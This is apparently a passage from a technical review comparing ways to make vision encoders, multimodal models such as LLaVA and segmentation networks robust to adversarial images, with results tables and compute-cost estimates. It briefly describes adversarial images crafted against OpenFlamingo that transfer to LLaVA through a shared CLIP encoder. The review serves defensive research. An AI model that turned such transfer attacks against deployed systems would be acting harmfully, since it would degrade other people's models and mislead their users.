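TeCoA and FARE both change only the encoder. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) also adversarially trained LLaVA's language model and the layer that connects it to the encoder, using the correct answers as training targets. The next table shows averages over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets, under strong task-specific attacks with a budget of 8/255. Their most successful type of encoder is AdvXL, which its developers trained on attacked images from the start, using a huge set of captioned web images.

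| Encoder | Adversarial training after the encoder | Captions: clean | Captions: attacked | Questions: clean | Questions: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| CLIP | Yes | 54.8 | 0.0 | 36.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | No | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| AdvXL | No | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXL | Yes | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

Hardening everything except the encoder nearly halved the quality of captions for clean images and gave no robustness. The language model receives only the encoder's output, so if an attacker can replace most of that output, no amount of training can recover what was in the picture. With a hardened encoder, the same training added 1.9 points in captioning and 4.3 in question answering, a small gain compared with the protection from the encoder itself.

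Updating the encoder's weights during this last step lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. The best version of this step therefore leaves the encoder unchanged, which is convenient for anyone who wants to share it.

Malik and colleagues blame FARE's lower scores on its requirement to stay close to CLIP's original features. They may be right, but AdvXL also had vastly more adversarial training, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Training with FARE's loss on web-scale data would help separate them. For now, developers can choose between a moderately robust encoder that works in existing systems and a more robust one that requires retraining the language model.

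Robustness on ImageNet is a poor guide to which encoders are worth training LLaVA with. An encoder adversarially trained only on ImageNet scored 7.3 in captioning under attack, compared with 54.3 on clean images. Malik and colleagues suggest running a test that needs little compute before training LLaVA. The developer fits a linear map from the new encoder's features to CLIP's, then measures how well the mapped features classify attacked images using CLIP's text vectors. The AdvXL encoders they tested did much better than the encoders hardened on ImageNet alone.

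### Segmentation from a hardened start

The best evidence for combining the strategies comes from segmentation. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) adversarially trained whole segmentation networks, starting from either an ordinary ImageNet encoder or one already hardened on ImageNet. Most of the hardened encoders came from their own earlier work. The segmentation layers always started from random weights.

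An attack with k steps needs k extra passes through the network for each image, so adversarial training takes k + 1 times as much compute as ordinary training. The "cost" column below is this factor multiplied by the number of training epochs. The results are mIoU on PASCAL VOC for UPerNet with a ConvNeXt-T encoder. The perturbation budget during training was 4/255.

| Encoder at the start | Attack steps | Passes through the data | Cost | Clean | Attacked, 4/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
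|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Hardened | 2 | 50 | 150 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 900 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 300 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| Hardened | 5 | 50 | 300 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 1,800 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 |

With two attack steps and 50 passes, training from a hardened start produced a fairly robust network, while training from an ordinary start produced one with no robustness. With five steps, the hardened start matched the ordinary start's results using a sixth of the compute. On ADE20K, a harder dataset, 32 passes from a hardened start gave an attacked mIoU of 13.7 at 4/255, compared with 12.8 after 128 passes from an ordinary one.

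These figures are also more trustworthy than most segmentation results because Croce and colleagues used a stronger test. Ordinary attacks on segmentation waste computation on pixels that are already misclassified. Their test combines three attacks that focus on the pixels still classified correctly. At 8/255, it reduced the mIoU of one of their hardened networks to 34.6, compared with 41.4 under an earlier attack.

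The experiment doesn't show how robust the hardened encoder would be if it were kept frozen and paired with a segmentation head trained on clean images. The adversarial training changed the encoder as well as the segmentation head, so the networks for PASCAL VOC and ADE20K end up with different encoders. The hardened encoder is therefore only a shared starting point that saves training time.

### A cost comparison

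Suppose a developer has n tasks. Let A be the cost of adversarially training one task's network from an ordinary encoder, S the cost of hardening a shared encoder, h the cost of a head trained on clean images, and U the cost of a task-specific top-up that starts from the hardened encoder. The totals are

- nA for separate hardening,
- S + nh for a shared encoder with cheap heads,
- S + nU for a shared encoder with a top-up for each task.

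Hardening one shared encoder and training a lightweight head for each task takes less compute than hardening each downstream model separately once the number of tasks, n, is greater than S/(A − h). Here S is the compute needed to harden the encoder, A is the compute needed to harden one downstream model, and h is the compute needed to train one head. If every task needs additional hardening, n has to be greater than S/(A − U), where U is the total compute per task, including that hardening.

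The segmentation experiment gives rough values. PASCAL VOC has 8,498 training images, so at 300 passes and a factor of 6, separate hardening takes about 15 million image passes. The images have about 4.5 times as many pixels as those used on ImageNet, so this equals about 68 million ImageNet-sized passes. A top-up from a hardened encoder takes a sixth of that, or 11 million. Croce and colleagues found that an encoder hardened with only 50 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million images and two attack steps works well, which puts S at 192 million passes. Training a linear head takes almost no compute, because the developer can run the frozen encoder once per image and store the features.

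| Number of tasks | Separate hardening | Shared encoder, cheap heads | Shared encoder, top-ups | Top-ups on a free hardened encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 192 | 203 | 11 |
| 3 | 205 | 192 | 226 | 34 |
| 10 | 682 | 192 | 306 | 114 |

All figures are in millions of passes. Sharing saves computing from the third task with low-compute heads and from the fourth with top-ups. The estimate assumes that computing grows with the number of pixels and that every task is the size of PASCAL VOC, and it leaves out the extra computing for the segmentation layers. It is also sensitive to S. Hardening with 300 passes through ImageNet instead of 50 would take six times as much computing, and with top-ups, sharing would take 21 tasks to make up for it.

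For CLIP, the compute needed to harden the encoder, S, is small compared with the compute already used to train it. FARE trains for two epochs on ImageNet with ten attack steps per image, which takes about 28 million image passes. CLIP's original training took 12.8 billion, so hardening adds about 0.2 per cent.

Hardening a shared encoder can also make each training step faster. For a small TiTok model, one step of label-free hardening took 1.17 seconds per image, compared with 2.56 seconds for adversarial training of the whole system, because label-free hardening involves fewer weights.

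Heads that take little compute to train are worthwhile only if they are robust, and their robustness varies a lot. LLaVA on the AdvXL encoder had most of its robustness without further hardening. On PASCAL VOC, the frozen DINO encoder hardened with DeACL kept an mIoU of only 2 under a task-specific attack at 8/255, while the networks that Croce and colleagues trained kept up to 36. The encoders differ in too many ways to compare fairly, but a developer who needs robust segmentation should probably plan to harden the downstream model as well.

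Training only the head on attacked images saves limited compute because every attack step still has to go through the encoder. The developer also can't store the features in advance, since the attack keeps changing them. Sharing a frozen encoder mainly saves compute and memory after training. A robot with three heads on one frozen encoder runs the encoder once per image, whereas three fully retrained networks need three encoders in memory and three runs.

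### Who pays when the encoder is public

Once someone has published a hardened encoder, most developers are in the position shown in the last column of the cost table. The publisher bears the whole cost of S but gets only a small part of the benefit, so companies may harden fewer encoders than would be worthwhile for everyone together.

Hardening the encoder can also protect people who may not know they were at risk. Schlarmann and colleagues made adversarial images for OpenFlamingo and tested them on LLaVA, which has a different language model but the same CLIP encoder. LLaVA's caption score fell from 115.5 to 25.5. Replacing the encoder with a FARE encoder hardened at 2/255 was enough to stop this particular attack, and LLaVA scored 115.9 on the same images.

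The hardened version also lowers clean accuracy, much more for some users than for others:

| Images | CLIP | FARE, hardened at 2/255 | FARE, hardened at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (everyday animals and vehicles) | 99.3% | 98.5% | 96.0% |
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 77.9% | 70.5% | 63.8% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6% | 25.4% | 18.3% |

A firm that classifies satellite images would lose 44 points of accuracy with the stronger encoder and 37 with the milder one. LLaVA also became more likely to report objects that weren't in the picture, and its score on a test of such errors fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with the stronger encoder. Both encoders are public, so users can choose between them.

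Developers who fine-tune the whole network may not face this loss. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020), detection and instance-segmentation models generally did better on ordinary images when they started from an adversarially trained encoder. The best of several hardening strengths beat the ordinary encoder on every task.

Attackers can download the hardened encoder too, so attacking it with knowledge of the defence is as easy as attacking the original. Methods that harden a private copy, such as Gen-AF and ZePAD, at least keep the final weights from attackers.
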